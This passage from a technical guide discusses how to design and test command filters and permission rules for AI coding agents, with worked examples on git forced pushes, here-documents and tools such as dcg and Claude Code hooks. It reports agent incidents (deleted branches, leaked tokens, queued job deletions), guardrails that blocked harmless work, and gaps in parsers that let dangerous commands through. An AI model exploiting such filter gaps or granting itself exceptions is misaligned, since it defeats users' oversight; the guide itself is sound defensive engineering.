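The guardrails did more good than harm on these tasks. Completion of harmless work fell by seven points, but this could be chance (p = 0.199). The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 17 points to a gain of 3, so a substantial loss is still possible. The increase in refusals is much less likely to be chance (p < 0.001).

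These figures can't serve as a false positive rate for a blocklist. The guardrails are instructions in the model's context and don't intercept commands, and the 19.3% is a share of runs, each with many commands. Every task also contained a trap, unlike most ordinary work, and the reviewers could tell which runs had guardrails. The study is more useful for showing how the model reacted. In 29 runs the guardrails prevented a bad action but also some harmless work, and Dai and Wang think the main remaining problem is getting the agent to continue safely after a guardrail takes effect. A filter's author could try to reduce this loss by naming the forbidden step in the refusal message and telling the model to continue with the rest.

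### What the 93% approval figure shows

Questions take up people's attention. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users approve 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and linked this to approval fatigue, in which people stop reading what they approve. By August, Anthropic's figure was 97%.

A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that users are fatigued. If Claude Code asked about all 10,000 commands in the example, an attentive user who refused only the 5 dangerous ones would approve 99.95%. A high rate does show that most prompts interrupted the user without changing what the agent did.

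Anthropic's August report contains better evidence, from an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who used the agent for a coding exercise. Once in each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of a permission prompt. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue would produce that decline, although the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking through them fastest from the start. But fatigue explains only part of the result, because more than four fifths of the testers approved the command even early on.

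The testers were not working on their own projects, and developers may read prompts more carefully when their own files are at stake. Anthropic's commercial interest is another reason to treat the result with caution. Even so, a prompt protects much less than a block does if the person answering it behaves anything like these testers.

Many users also turn off permission prompts. According to Anthropic, 62% have either used the mode that skips them or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. The figure combines the two steps, although the first is more drastic, and it doesn't measure how many users took either step because of needless prompts.

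### How much noise people tolerate

For *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson looked for experiments on how many false alarms security staff would tolerate and found none. He relied instead on studies of operators in places such as power stations, paper mills and large ships. These suggested to him that most operators would have lost all faith in a device by the time half its alarms were false.

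There is more practical experience with static analysis, in which a tool searches source code for faults without running it. Google sets stricter limits for checks whose mistakes are more disruptive. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* reports that a check must produce no "effective false positives" if it stops code from compiling, but may produce up to 10% if it only comments during code review. An effective false positive is a report after which the developer takes no positive action, even if the report was correct. Developers can click "Not useful" on a report, and if they do so too often, the responsible team disables the check until its author improves it.

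Google adopted these limits after earlier failures. In 2011 it stopped showing results in code reviews from FindBugs, a tool for Java programs, partly because false positives had made users lose confidence in it. In a later book chapter, Google describes a checker for web pages that was wrong so often that developers usually hid its results, and the company eventually switched it off for everyone. According to the same chapter, the overall rate of effective false positives in code review is just under 5%.

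Coverity, which sells static analysis to other firms, used looser limits. It aimed to keep false reports from its established checks below 20%, and found that customers easily began to ignore the tool when the rate rose above 30%.

These percentages are shares of reports, so they correspond to 100% minus precision, not to the false positive rate. A limit of 10% false reports means a precision of 90%, which in the example requires a false positive rate of about 1 in 19,000. If an author instead let the filter block 10% of harmless commands, the false positive rate would be nearly two thousand times too high.

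These limits come from companies' experience rather than from experiments, and they need adjusting for a blocklist. Ordinary bugs are probably much more common in new code than dangerous commands are in an agent's work, so a code checker can reach 90% precision more easily than a blocklist can. But a blocking rule interrupts work much as a failed compilation does, so Google's strictest limit is the closest match.

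### The case for accepting many wrong blocks

One missed deletion can do more harm than hundreds of interruptions. Anthropic's internal log of agents' mistakes includes deleted branches in a remote copy of a project, an engineer's access token uploaded to a shared cluster, and attempted changes to a live database. Anthropic also reports that an agent queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. Commands that seem routine can be just as destructive. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean`, which normally removes compiled output but in this case deletes a project's source code and git history.

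Suppose, using invented figures, that a wrong block wastes two minutes and a missed dangerous command takes a working week, or 2,400 minutes, to repair. Over the 10,000 commands in the example, the filter with a false positive rate of 1% wastes 200 minutes and saves 11,400 minutes. More than 95% of its blocks are wrong, but it still saves 57 times as much time as it wastes. On this view, low precision mainly reflects how rare dangerous commands are and is no reason to reject a filter.

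Some users of static analysis also accept many false positives in exchange for finding real bugs. O'Callahan (2017), in *Rising Tolerance For Static Analysis False Positives?*, recalls that when he was a graduate student, researchers believed nobody would use a tool with many false positives. He later saw developers in some fields tolerate high rates. One of his examples is a very expensive tool that misses obvious bugs and flags code at random. Its users still consider it worthwhile because of the bugs it does find.

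The calculation is sound as long as the filter stays on. But it would justify wrongly blocking up to 57% of harmless commands, and developers would soon switch off such a filter and lose all its protection. If wrong blocks raise the chance that developers switch the filter off by only ten percentage points, the expected loss is 1,140 minutes, more than five times the 200 minutes of direct interruption. The damage a missed harmful command can do is therefore also a reason to keep wrong blocks rare.

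### An expected-cost rule

Both sides of the argument fit into one comparison, which an author can make for each pattern. Let p be the share of the pattern's matches that are dangerous, M the cost when a dangerous command runs, and W the cost of a wrong block, including its effect on people's willingness to keep the filter. Blocking costs (1 − p) × W per match on average, and letting the command run costs p × M. Blocking is cheaper when:

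```
p > W / (W + M)
```

If a wrong block wastes 2 minutes (W) and the damage from a missed dangerous command takes 2,400 minutes to repair (M), blocking a pattern saves time overall when more than about 1 in 1,200 of its matches is dangerous. For a second pattern, whose damage takes only 5 minutes to repair, more than 2 in 7 matches must be dangerous. A single precision target for the whole filter would be too strict for the first pattern or too lenient for the second.

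*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the same trade-off for intrusion alarms, where responding to every alarm is expensive and ignoring them makes the system useless. Rules for when to respond are a compromise, and a command filter can similarly choose among several responses.

The estimate of M should start from whether anyone can undo the damage. On Anthropic's severity scale, 0 is a fully reversible action in the local workspace, such as overwriting a scratch file, 7 is production-level harm, such as deleting rows from a live database, and 10 is irreversible harm to a whole company. Backups lower M without changing the filter. Wu and colleagues take a snapshot of the workspace before each command, which makes local damage recoverable, but a snapshot cannot retrieve data that has already left the machine.

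### Choosing between block, ask, warn and log

A filter that finds a match can block the command, ask a person, let the command run with a warning to the model or user, or let it run and only log the match. The table compares the average time lost with each response for two commands. One deletes a live database with no backup (M = 2,400 minutes). The other deletes a folder whose contents are all stored in git, so restoring it takes five minutes. For both commands, 5% of matches are dangerous, which here means that somebody needed what the command deleted.

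| Response | Average cost per match | Database without a backup | Folder stored in git |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block | (1 − p) × W | 1.9 minutes | 1.9 minutes |
| Ask | question + p × (1 − d) × M | 104 minutes | 0.7 minutes |
| Warn | warning + p × M after any quicker repair | 120 minutes | 0.23 minutes |
| Log | p × M | 120 minutes | 0.25 minutes |

In the table, a question takes half a minute, and the person refuses a share d of dangerous commands, set to 13.6% from Anthropic's experiment. A warning takes a tenth of a minute and halves the time needed to restore the folder, but it can't bring back the database. All the inputs except d are invented, and an author should replace them with local estimates.

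For the database, blocking results in by far the smallest loss. Asking results in almost as much loss as doing nothing, because most people in the experiment approved the dangerous command. If a wrong block wastes two minutes, the person would have to catch about 99% of dangerous commands before asking became better than blocking.

Asking makes more sense when the agent has a legitimate need for the command and a wrong block wastes a lot of time. If running the command by hand takes someone half an hour, W rises to 30 minutes, and asking becomes the better choice once the person being asked catches about 77%. A careful reviewer might manage that for a few production changes a week, but probably not for dozens of prompts an hour. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Questions about harmless commands use up the attention such reviews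 need, so the half minute in the table understates their effect.

For the folder, blocking is the worst response, and warning and logging differ too little to matter. Google avoids compiler warnings altogether because its developers repeatedly ignored them, which is a good reason not to send people warnings they can't act on. A language model may respond differently because the warning becomes part of the text it works from. A warning is worth trying if it gives the model something specific to do, such as checking that git has a copy of the deleted files. Otherwise, a log entry is enough.

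In an unattended run, a wrong block may end the whole job. If that wastes eight hours of work, W is 480 minutes, and blocking loses an average of 456 minutes per match, compared with 120 for letting the command run. Blocking the database deletion would then be worthwhile only if the deletion meant losing more than about 150 hours of work. Many owners would put the loss far higher. A better solution is to let the agent skip the blocked step, finish the rest of the task and report what it left undone, which brings W back to a few minutes.

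## Writing a rule that catches the dangerous command and little else

A blocklist entry copied from one frightening command is usually too wide in some places and too narrow in others. The following procedure starts from the damage and leaves the pattern until later:

1. Name the harm in one sentence.
2. List the ordinary uses of the same program, flag and words.
3. Split the line into commands and each command into tokens.
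4. Test the program, the subcommand and the exact flag.
5. Limit the operand, which is the file, branch or table that the command acts on.
6. Add narrow exceptions for harmless commands that still match.
7. Write a message that tells the agent what to do instead.

Forced pushes in git make a good worked example, because they differ from everyday pushes by a single flag.

### The harm and the ordinary uses

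An ordinary `git push` uploads new commits to a remote branch, and git refuses the push if that branch has commits the local one lacks. With `--force` or `-f`, git replaces the remote branch anyway. This does harm when it removes other people's commits from a shared branch.

Stating the harm this way helps with borderline cases. `git push --force-with-lease`, a safer form of forced push, rarely causes this harm, but a team that objects to any rewriting of shared history would name a different harm and block this flag too. Destructive Command Guard (dcg), a hook for coding agents started by Jeffrey Emanuel, supports both policies. According to *destructive_command_guard 0.5.6*, dcg's standard rules allow `--force-with-lease`, and an optional set called `strict_git` blocks every forced push.

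The list of ordinary uses should come from the project's own scripts, documentation and command logs. The six classes of false positives described earlier can serve as a checklist for gaps. For forced pushes, a short invented list might look like this:

- `git push --force-with-lease origin topic` is the safer variant.
- `git push --follow-tags` also uploads version labels.
- `git push origin quick-fix` uploads a branch whose name contains `-f`.
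- `git commit -m "Explain git push --force"` stores a message.
- `git log --grep="git push -f"` searches old messages.
- `git push origin main && rm -f build.log` makes an ordinary push and then deletes a log file.

### Three versions of the rule

The first version of the rule is the substring `git push --force`. The second is the regex `git push.*(-f|--force)`, in which the vertical bar means "or". The third splits the line into commands, splits each command into tokens, and blocks a command only if the program is `git`, the subcommand is `push` and a later token is exactly `-f` or `--force`.

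| Command | Substring | Regex | Exact tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dangerous** | | | |
| `git push --force origin main` | match | match | match |
| `git push -f origin main` | no match | match | match |
| `git push origin main --force` | no match | match | match |
| **Harmless** | | | |
| `git push --force-with-lease origin topic` | match | match | no match |
| `git push --follow-tags` | no match | match | no match |
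| `git push origin quick-fix` | no match | match | no match |
| `git commit -m "Explain git push --force"` | match | match | no match |
| `git log --grep="git push -f"` | no match | match | no match |
| `git push origin main && rm -f build.log` | no match | match | no match |
| **Dangerous commands caught** | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| **Harmless commands caught** | 2 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

The substring misses two dangerous commands because it matches only one spelling of the flag, in one position. It catches `--force-with-lease` because nothing in the pattern marks the end of the flag, and it catches the commit message because a text search doesn't distinguish quoted text from the rest of the command.

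The regex matches all three dangerous commands, but it also matches every harmless one. The `-f` causes most of these false positives. It matches the second hyphen and first letter of `--follow-tags` and `--force-with-lease`, and the middle of `quick-fix`. It also matches the start of `--force`, so the second alternative in the brackets is redundant. In the last command, `.*` continues past the `&&` and reaches the `-f` that belongs to `rm`.

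The third version compares whole tokens, so `--follow-tags`, `--force-with-lease` and `quick-fix` don't match either flag. The commit and the search fail the subcommand test. The rule splits the last line into two commands, a push without force and an `rm` that isn't a git command.

These nine commands illustrate the mechanisms but can't establish a false positive rate. Even if the six harmless ones were a random sample, a filter that wrongly blocked 39% of harmless commands would still pass all six about one time in twenty. The commands were also chosen to expose faults in the first two versions of the rule. The third version still wrongly blocks `git push --force --dry-run origin main`, which only reports what git would do.

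### Improving the regex instead

Many published rules keep the regex but change its ending. *Command Safety*, part of the documentation for Captain Hook, a Python library for writing hooks, uses `git\s+push\s+--force(?!-)`. The negative lookahead `(?!-)` prevents a match if the next character is a hyphen, which excludes `--force-with-lease`. As a plain search over the nine commands, however, the regex catches only one of the three dangerous ones and still matches the commit message.

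dcg uses `git\s+push\s+.*--force(?![-a-z])`, which allows other text before the flag. That catches two of the three, and a separate pattern covers `-f`. The `.*` still lets a match reach into the next command if the filter tests the whole line.

A lookahead is a reasonable fix when the only problem is that the rule also matches one longer flag, but it doesn't show which command a flag belongs to or whether the shell will run the text.

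### Splitting the line before testing it

The third version of the rule can be written in a few lines of pseudocode:

```
for command in commands_on(line):
    program, subcommand, rest = parts_of(command)
    if program == "git" and subcommand == "push":
        if "-f" in rest or "--force" in rest:
            block
```

Here `rest` is a list of tokens, so `in` compares whole tokens. Most of the effort goes into the two helper functions. The first should use an existing shell parser instead of splitting the text at every `&&`, because a quoted commit message can also contain `&&`.

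Claude Code's permission rules show how much a parser has to cover. According to Anthropic, Claude Code splits a line at `&&`, `||`, `;`, `|`, `|&`, `&` and line breaks. For rules that block a command or ask for approval, it also checks inside loops and command substitutions, which are commands whose output the shell inserts into the line. An ask rule for `git clean *` therefore prompts for `echo "$(git clean -f)"`, in which the shell runs git despite the quotation marks.

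Substitutions matter for ordinary commit messages because programmers often put backticks around commands in prose, and the shell treats backticks inside double quotes as a substitution. Compare these two lines:

```
git commit -m "Explain git push --force"
git commit -m "Explain `git push --force`"
```

The first line only stores text, but the second performs a forced push before git records the commit. An agent could easily write the second line by accident, and blocking it would be correct even though the block looks like a false positive. With single quotes around the message, the second line would be harmless too.

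The helper also has to find the real program. Commands such as `timeout 30 npm test` start with a wrapper, a program that runs another program. Claude Code removes a fixed set of wrappers, including `timeout`, `nice` and `nohup`, before it compares the command with its rules. It also skips any variable assignments at the start of the command when checking a blocking rule, but only assignments to certain variables known to be safe when checking an allowing rule. dcg shortens `/usr/bin/git` to `git` when the path names the program to run, but not when it is an argument.

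Parsing a line doesn't help if the rule then ignores how its parts are connected. Captain Hook's example rule against piping a download into a shell checks three things: the line runs `curl`, it uses a redirect, and one of its programs is `sh` or `bash`. Because the program's name must match exactly, `shasum` doesn't trigger the rule. But this constructed line appears to meet all three conditions:

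```
curl https://example.com/data.json > data.json && bash build.sh
```

The shell runs a local build script, not the downloaded file. A better rule would check whether the output of `curl` goes into the shell.

### Limiting the operand

Forced pushes are often routine. A developer who combines five commits on a personal branch into one has rewritten that branch's history, and git then rejects a normal push. `git push --force origin my-topic` is harmless if nobody else uses `my-topic`, but the exact-token rule blocks it.

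A rule against forced pushes is safer if it exempts known personal branches and blocks all other destinations than if it blocks only pushes that name `main`. Git accepts several ways of writing a destination, and `git push --force` without an operand takes its destination from the project's settings, so a rule that looks for `main` can miss some pushes to it. If all of an agent's branches start with `agent/`, for instance, the rule can allow a forced push when its only destination is a branch with that prefix. The rule still blocks a forced push that names no destination, and the message can include an instruction to name the branch.

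A hook could instead use git to check which branch is current. That works for a single command, but an earlier command on the same line may change the folder or branch before the push runs.

dcg limits the operand of `rm -rf` in a similar way. It allows the command inside the standard temporary directories and blocks it elsewhere, on the grounds that a typing error or a wrong variable can delete important files. This removes the false positive on `rm -rf /tmp/build` but not the one on `rm -rf node_modules`. In the documentation's own diagram, a user asks the agent to delete the build artifacts, and the agent runs `rm -rf ./build`. The standard rules would block that command, even though the user asked for it and a build can probably recreate the folder. The documentation suggests an exception for exactly this case.

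### Keeping exceptions narrow

An exception should use the same parsing as the rule it modifies. To allow dry runs of a forced push, the rule can exempt a push command if one of that command's own tokens is `--dry-run` or `-n`. If the exception searched the whole line for `-n` instead, an unrelated `-n` in another command would let a real forced push through.

A safe flag doesn't always make a command safe. `git restore --staged file.txt` removes a file from the next commit without touching the user's edits, but adding `--worktree` makes git discard those edits. dcg allows the first form and blocks the second, so its exception has to check that `--staged` is present and `--worktree` is absent.

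Users of dcg can also add exceptions of their own, which vary widely in scope:

- An entry for a rule switches off that rule in the project, for the user or for the whole system.
- An entry for an exact command allows only that text, such as `rm -rf ./build`.
- An entry for a pattern allows a family of commands, and the user has to acknowledge the risk in the file.
- A one-time code allows one blocked command in the same directory for 24 hours, or for a single use if the user chooses that.

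The documentation recommends allowlisting a whole rule, but most false positives need only a narrower exception. A user who wants to delete one build folder should allow that exact command, because switching off the rule would also allow every other deletion it covers. Entries can include a reason and an expiry date, which is useful for exceptions needed only during a migration or a temporary job.

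dcg also has an exception that depends on the state of the project. When git stops halfway through a rebase, the usual recovery includes `git checkout -- .`, which discards uncommitted edits and which dcg normally blocks. If git's own folders show that a rebase is in progress, dcg allows this command and a few close relatives. It keeps blocking `git reset --hard`, `git clean -f` and forced pushes. If the rebase has already finished, a separate command issues a permit that lasts two minutes by default and expires after one use. This uses a fact that the command's text lacks, and it affects only four rules.

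### Which rule wins

Whether an exception works depends on the order in which the software applies its rules. Claude Code applies deny rules first, so an allow rule for `git push --force-with-lease *` can't make an exception to a deny rule for `git push *`. Whoever writes the rules has to narrow the deny rule itself.

A hook can't override a deny rule, but according to Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, it can block a command that an allow rule permits. Someone who needs complicated exceptions can therefore allow all shell commands in the settings and put the blocking tests and their exceptions in one hook script. Commands that the script lets through then run without the ordinary prompts, so this setup suits only users who have already decided to do without them.

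OpenAI says that when several rules match a command, its coding agent, Codex, applies the strictest one, so "forbidden" overrides "prompt", which overrides "allow". dcg uses the opposite order for its built-in patterns. It first checks 34 safe patterns and allows the command as soon as one matches. If none match, it checks 16 destructive patterns. This lets it allow `git checkout -b feature`, which creates a branch, while still blocking `git checkout -- file.txt`, which discards edits.

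| Software | Order | Where to put an exception to a block |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's permission rules | deny, ask, allow | in a narrower deny rule |
| Claude Code with a blocking hook | the hook's block overrides allow rules | in the hook script |
| Codex | forbidden, prompt, allow | in a narrower forbidden rule |
| dcg's built-in patterns | safe, destructive, allow by default | in a safe pattern |

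When blocking rules come first, an over-broad block overrides correct exceptions and causes false positives that users notice. When exceptions come first, an over-broad exception overrides correct blocks, and nobody may notice until a dangerous command has run. The safe patterns in dcg, which outnumber the destructive ones by more than two to one, therefore need at least as much testing.

### Wildcard rules in Claude Code

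Claude Code's wildcard rules can express much of the forced-push rule without a script. These three deny rules cover the example:

```
Bash(git push --force *)
Bash(git push -f *)
Bash(git push * --force)
```

Under the matching behavior that Anthropic documents, the three rules catch all three dangerous commands and none of the six harmless ones. In the first rule, the space before the asterisk excludes `--force-with-lease`. All three rules must match from the beginning of a command, so they don't catch the commit message or the search through old messages. Claude Code splits the last test line before matching, so it doesn't treat the `-f` of `rm` as part of the push.

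The rules have limits of their own. Flags can appear in further positions, and each arrangement needs another entry. An asterisk also matches any text, including spaces and quoted words. If the author added `Bash(git push * --force *)` to cover a flag in the middle, it would also match this constructed command:

```
git push origin main -o "note: no --force here"
```

The `-o` flag sends a note to the server, and `--force` is only part of that note. A rule that matches whole tokens would allow this command because the note is a single token.

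A deny rule can block harmless commands if an asterisk takes the place of the subcommand. In `Bash(git * main)`, which might be written to protect the main branch, the asterisk matches everything between `git` and `main`. The rule would block `git log --oneline main`, which only displays history, and `git checkout main`, which switches to the branch. Anthropic advises putting the asterisk after the subcommand.

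Codex represents a rule as a list of tokens from the start of a command, with alternatives at any position. A rule with `git`, then `push`, then either `-f` or `--force` would catch the first two dangerous commands but miss the third, because its flag comes after the branch. An ordered list of tokens avoids accidental matches inside words, but it can't match a flag wherever it appears in the command.

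### Text that the shell does not run

Mentions of dangerous commands cause trouble even for careful patterns, especially when agents write documents from the shell. Suppose an agent keeps a journal and records a refusal with this command:

```
cat >> journal.md <<'EOF'
The hook refused rm -rf / today.
I will clean the build folder another way.
EOF
```

The lines between the two `EOF` markers are a here-document, a block of text that the shell passes to a program as input. Here `cat` adds the text to a file. A filter that searches the whole command for `rm -rf /` blocks the journal entry. If the agent tries to record that new refusal the same way, the filter blocks that entry too.

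One repair is to remove here-document bodies before searching. Another is to match `rm` only at the start of a command, meaning at the beginning of the text or after a line break or an operator. A third is to use a tokenizer, which splits the text into tokens while keeping quoted strings together. The table shows how these repairs perform on constructed text, assuming a tokenizer that handles quotation marks but not here-documents.

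| Harmless text | Search everything | Remove here-document bodies | Anchor at command starts | Use a tokenizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The journal entry above | match | no match | no match | no match |
| The same entry with a line that starts `rm -rf / is blocked` | match | no match | match | match |
| `echo 'Never run rm -rf /'` | match | match | no match | no match |
| `echo 'cd /tmp; rm -rf /'` | match | match | match | no match |

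Removing here-document bodies is the smallest change and fixes both journal entries, but it doesn't prevent false positives from text in `echo`, `printf` or a commit message given with `-m`. It can also hide real commands from the filter, because a shell that receives a here-document runs it as a program. The filter has to keep the body if the receiving program is a shell or another interpreter, and it must resume checking after the closing marker.

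Anchoring a rule to the start of a command stops it from matching phrases in the middle of a sentence. This fails when quoted text contains a semicolon, because a regex that looks for operators treats the quoted semicolon as an operator. An anchored rule also needs a list of wrappers, or it will miss commands that another program starts.

A tokenizer handles both `echo` lines correctly. A simple one may still treat every line of a here-document as a command, and it can fail on ordinary prose. Python's standard function for splitting shell text, `shlex.split`, raises an error if the journal entry contains "don't", because the apostrophe opens a quotation that never closes. Even a perfect tokenizer can't determine whether a quoted token is data, because that depends on the program that receives it.

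The remaining option is to ask the user instead of blocking. The user can then approve the journal entry, but the false match remains, so they get a needless prompt each time. Asking is a sensible fallback for text that the filter can't interpret, but a poor replacement for fixing a match that occurs every day.

A filter that combines here-document handling with a tokenizer passes all four examples in the table. Its author must still decide which here-documents count as data, and two published filters have recently changed their rules for this. One of them, runok, used to search every here-document for command substitutions, which wrongly blocked commit messages and similar prose. If the opening marker is in quotation marks, as in `<<'EOF'`, the shell leaves the body exactly as written, so text in backticks stays text. According to runok's *Next (unreleased)*, the new version no longer scans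 these quoted here-documents for nested commands.

If the marker is unquoted, the shell does run substitutions in the body. The release notes of cc-safety-net, another filter for coding agents, describe a narrower change for this case. The filter now treats the body as literal data if it contains no dollar sign, backtick or backslash, because the shell then has nothing to replace. It still scans all other bodies, since the shell might change or run something in them. This leaves some false positives, such as a note that mentions both a price in dollars and a dangerous command.

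### How dcg separates commands from data

dcg goes further and assigns a category to each part of a line before it applies most patterns. Command words and unquoted arguments count as executed text, which the filter must check. So does inline code, such as the argument of `bash -c` or `python -c`. Comments need no check, single-quoted strings count as data, and other quoted arguments depend on the program that receives them. When the context is unclear, dcg treats the text as executed.

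This is why dcg can allow `grep "git reset --hard" documentation.md` and block `bash -c "git reset --hard"`, although both contain the same words in the same quotation marks. Here-documents and inline code go through three more steps:

1. A quick regex search looks for signs of embedded text, such as `<<` or `python -c`. If there are none, this part of the check ends.
2. dcg extracts the embedded text, up to limits on its size and on the time this takes.
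3. It parses the extracted text in its own language and looks for dangerous calls. If the text is a shell script, dcg takes out the commands and checks each one from the start.

dcg's targets are under 0.1 milliseconds for ordinary pattern matching and under 5 milliseconds for the full here-document check. These targets suggest that parsing need not slow an agent down noticeably.

The categories treat unquoted arguments as executed text, so applying them strictly would flag `echo never run git reset --hard`, although `echo` only prints the words. The classification suits the problem well, but the size of its effect is unknown because the documentation claims "a significant reduction in false positives" without giving a rate before or after.

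The documentation also describes dcg's priorities in two conflicting ways. In one passage, a few extra prompts are acceptable if dcg never allows a dangerous command. In another, blocking a legitimate command is more disruptive than missing a dangerous one. Accordingly, dcg allows a command if its analysis fails or takes longer than 200 milliseconds. In some of these cases it still checks for a short list of critical patterns, and users can make it block when the here-document analysis fails. An author needs to choose between these priorities for each rule by comparing the harm of missing a dangerous command with that of blocking a legitimate one, because the choice determines what happens to every line that the parser can't handle.

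### Claude Code's "if" condition

A hook in Claude Code can get some of the same benefit from the optional condition described earlier, which its settings call `if`. A hook for pushes might contain these settings, adapted from an example by Anthropic:

```
"type": "command",
"if": "Bash(git push *)",
"command": "${CLAUDE_PROJECT_DIR}/.claude/hooks/check-push.sh"
```

Claude Code compares the condition with each command on the line, so the commit message and the search through old messages never reach the script. Even if the script used the poor regex from the second version of the rule, it would block four harmless commands instead of six.

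The condition doesn't change what the script receives, however. For `git push origin main && rm -f build.log`, the first command satisfies the condition, and the script then gets the whole line. The regex finds the `-f` of `rm` and blocks the line. Anthropic's own example for `rm` has the same weakness, because its script searches the full text for `rm -rf`. It would wrongly block this constructed line:

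```
rm old.log && git commit -m "Stop using rm -rf"
```

The script runs only because of `rm old.log`, but the commit message triggers the block. An author can avoid this by having the script split the line again and test only the matching command.

If Claude Code can't work out which commands a line contains, it starts the script regardless of the condition, which is the opposite of dcg's default. This protects recall, but it also sends the most complicated lines to any text search in the script. Anthropic describes the condition as "best-effort" and recommends permission rules for a firm block. dcg's classification separates text from commands within the check, while the `if` condition only decides whether to start the check. For a single rule about one program, though, the condition and a short parsing script are much easier to maintain than dcg's classification.

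### A message the agent can follow

A message such as "dangerous command blocked" gives the agent little to work with, especially if the line contained several commands. For a forced push, a more useful message might read:

```
Blocked: this forced push could remove other people's commits from main.
Fetch and merge the remote changes, then push without --force.
On your own branch, use --force-with-lease.
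If neither works, leave the push, finish the other steps and report it.
```

The first line states the harm, which also helps the agent or a person recognise a mistaken block. The next two give ways to finish the job, and the last keeps one refusal from ending the whole task.

Captain Hook has separate fields for the reason and the hint, and its hint for forced pushes is also `--force-with-lease`. dcg's suggestion depends on the type of command. For `git clean`, it suggests the dry run, `git clean -n`, which it allows.

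A filter's suggested alternatives need testing against its own rules. When dcg blocks `DROP TABLE`, it suggests `TRUNCATE` for users who only want to remove the data. But `TRUNCATE` deletes every row in the table, and dcg's PostgreSQL rules block it as well. An agent that followed the advice would be blocked again, or would lose the data if that rule were off. The documentation also suggests replacing `git reset --hard` with `git stash` followed by `git reset --hard`. The stash saves the changes, but the reset still matches the rule.

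Two hooks can also contradict each other. dcg recommends `git stash` before several destructive commands, while Captain Hook's example file blocks `git stash` and recommends a temporary commit. A team that installs both sets of rules should rewrite one of the messages.

A block message shouldn't show the agent how to grant itself an exception. When dcg blocks a command in Codex, it gives the model the reason but leaves out the commands that would add an allowlist entry or a one-time permission. A person can still add either one.

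### What each improvement can cost

Every repair in this procedure makes a rule cover less text or fewer commands. An exception can apply to a command that its author never considered, and text that the filter treats as data can turn out to be a program. A parser can also split a line differently from the shell that runs it. Any of these can let through a dangerous command that the rule used to block, and users are unlikely to report it because nothing interrupts their work.

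Under the invented figures used earlier, a change to the rule against severe damage must remove 1,200 wrong blocks to make up for each additional dangerous command it lets through. For damage that takes five minutes to repair, removing three is enough. A generous exception may therefore make sense for a folder that git can restore, but not for a live database.

The rule's author should measure recall again after every change, including changes to exceptions, the parser and the list of programs whose arguments count as data. Rerunning the harmless command that prompted the fix isn't enough, because deleting the whole rule would also let that command through.

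## Testing a filter against harmless look-alikes

A useful test of a filter needs both dangerous and harmless commands. With only one kind, a filter could get a perfect score by blocking everything or by blocking nothing. The harmless commands also have to be similar enough to the dangerous ones that an overly broad rule would block them.

### A test with only dangerous commands

*A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (Madatha, 2026) describes Rel(AI)Build, a set of controls that a company can put around its coding agents. It includes a blocklist in which each pattern is based on a documented type of attack on software projects. Madatha tested the blocklist with 20 commands and file paths constructed to match its patterns, and it caught all 20. He warns that these results carry "no information about field effectiveness", because they only confirm that hand-written patterns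 match text written for them.

None of the 20 commands tested was harmless, and the paper reports no other test of the blocklist on harmless commands, so its false positive rate is unknown. The paper does report tests of both rejection and acceptance for a different control, which checks what tools each agent may use. This control rejected all 15 agent definitions with forbidden tools and accepted all 237 definitions in the project's own registry.

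A wrong block in Rel(AI)Build can delay a lot of work. The blocklist applies to every agent, including the one that coordinates the others. After an agent writes files, a second scan checks the added lines, and the project can't leave its current phase until that scan passes.

The paper also reports how a regex performed on text that wasn't written to test it. In a survey of 10,008 public code repositories, Madatha used a regex to find permission settings in agents' configuration files, then checked the 37 matches by hand and found that 6 were wrong. This regex isn't part of the blocklist, and the share of wrong matches isn't a false positive rate, but the result is a useful contrast to the 20 out of 20.

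### Building the missing half

The best harmless test case matches a dangerous command in everything except what makes it dangerous. Madatha gives each pattern's name and the technique it blocks but not the regex, so the harmless test cases below are constructed from his descriptions of the techniques.

| Technique on the blocklist | Safe counterpart | Can a text rule tell them apart? |
|---|---|---|
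| `npx -y`, which downloads and runs a package without asking | `npx -y create-vite my-app`, which sets up a new web project | Yes, with a list of approved packages |
| Installing from a particular git commit | `pip install git+https://example.com/tool@3f9c2ab`, after a colleague has reviewed that commit | Only with a list of reviewed commits |
| `git config --global`, which changes git's settings for all of a user's projects | `git config --global user.email dev@example.com` | Yes, by the name of the setting |
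| Piping a download into a shell | The Rust project's official installer | It can recognise the address, but trusting it is a policy decision |
| Starting a process that outlives its parent (`detached: true` in JavaScript) | A test script that starts a local web server this way | No |
| Writing to places that start programs automatically | Saving `deploy/systemd/shop.service` inside a project | Yes, by the full path |
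| Changing `core.hooksPath`, the folder of scripts that git runs at moments such as a commit | `git config core.hooksPath .githooks` in the team's own project | No |
| Writing to `.git/config` | `grep url .git/config` | Usually, because the command only reads |

Setting the email address with `git config` is the easiest case. A rule can block `core.hooksPath` and other settings that make git run programs, while allowing `user.email` and `user.name`. Someone still has to decide that changing the name and email is acceptable. The instructions for Rel(AI)Build's own git agent forbid it to use `git config` at all, so blocking this command would be correct for that agent.

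A text rule can check the package name in an `npx -y` command against a list of approved packages. The dangerous counterpart of `npx -y create-vite` is the same command with an unknown package. Approving a name doesn't fix the version, so `npx` may later fetch a newer one. A team that worries about this can approve each name together with a version number.

A commit identifier is a string of hexadecimal digits, and nothing in it indicates whether the commit has been reviewed. The filter has to check a record of reviews, which works only if the team keeps one.

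The official installer is harder to judge, because the script at a familiar address may have changed. Madatha traces the pattern to the Codecov incident of 2021, in which an attacker altered a script that Codecov, a company that measures test coverage, served from its own website. An exception for official addresses would have let that script through. A better regex can't solve this problem, but a team can reasonably accept the risk for a few installers, or block them all and have the agent download the script and verify its checksum before running it.

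A harmful `core.hooksPath` command and its harmless look-alike can be identical. Madatha is concerned about an unfamiliar repository whose instructions steer the agent into pointing git at different hook scripts. Running `git config core.hooksPath .githooks` is risky in such a repository, but many teams use the same line in their own projects to share checks. A rule based only on the command's text can't block the first and allow the second, so the test case has to include where the repository came from, and the filter has to receive that information.

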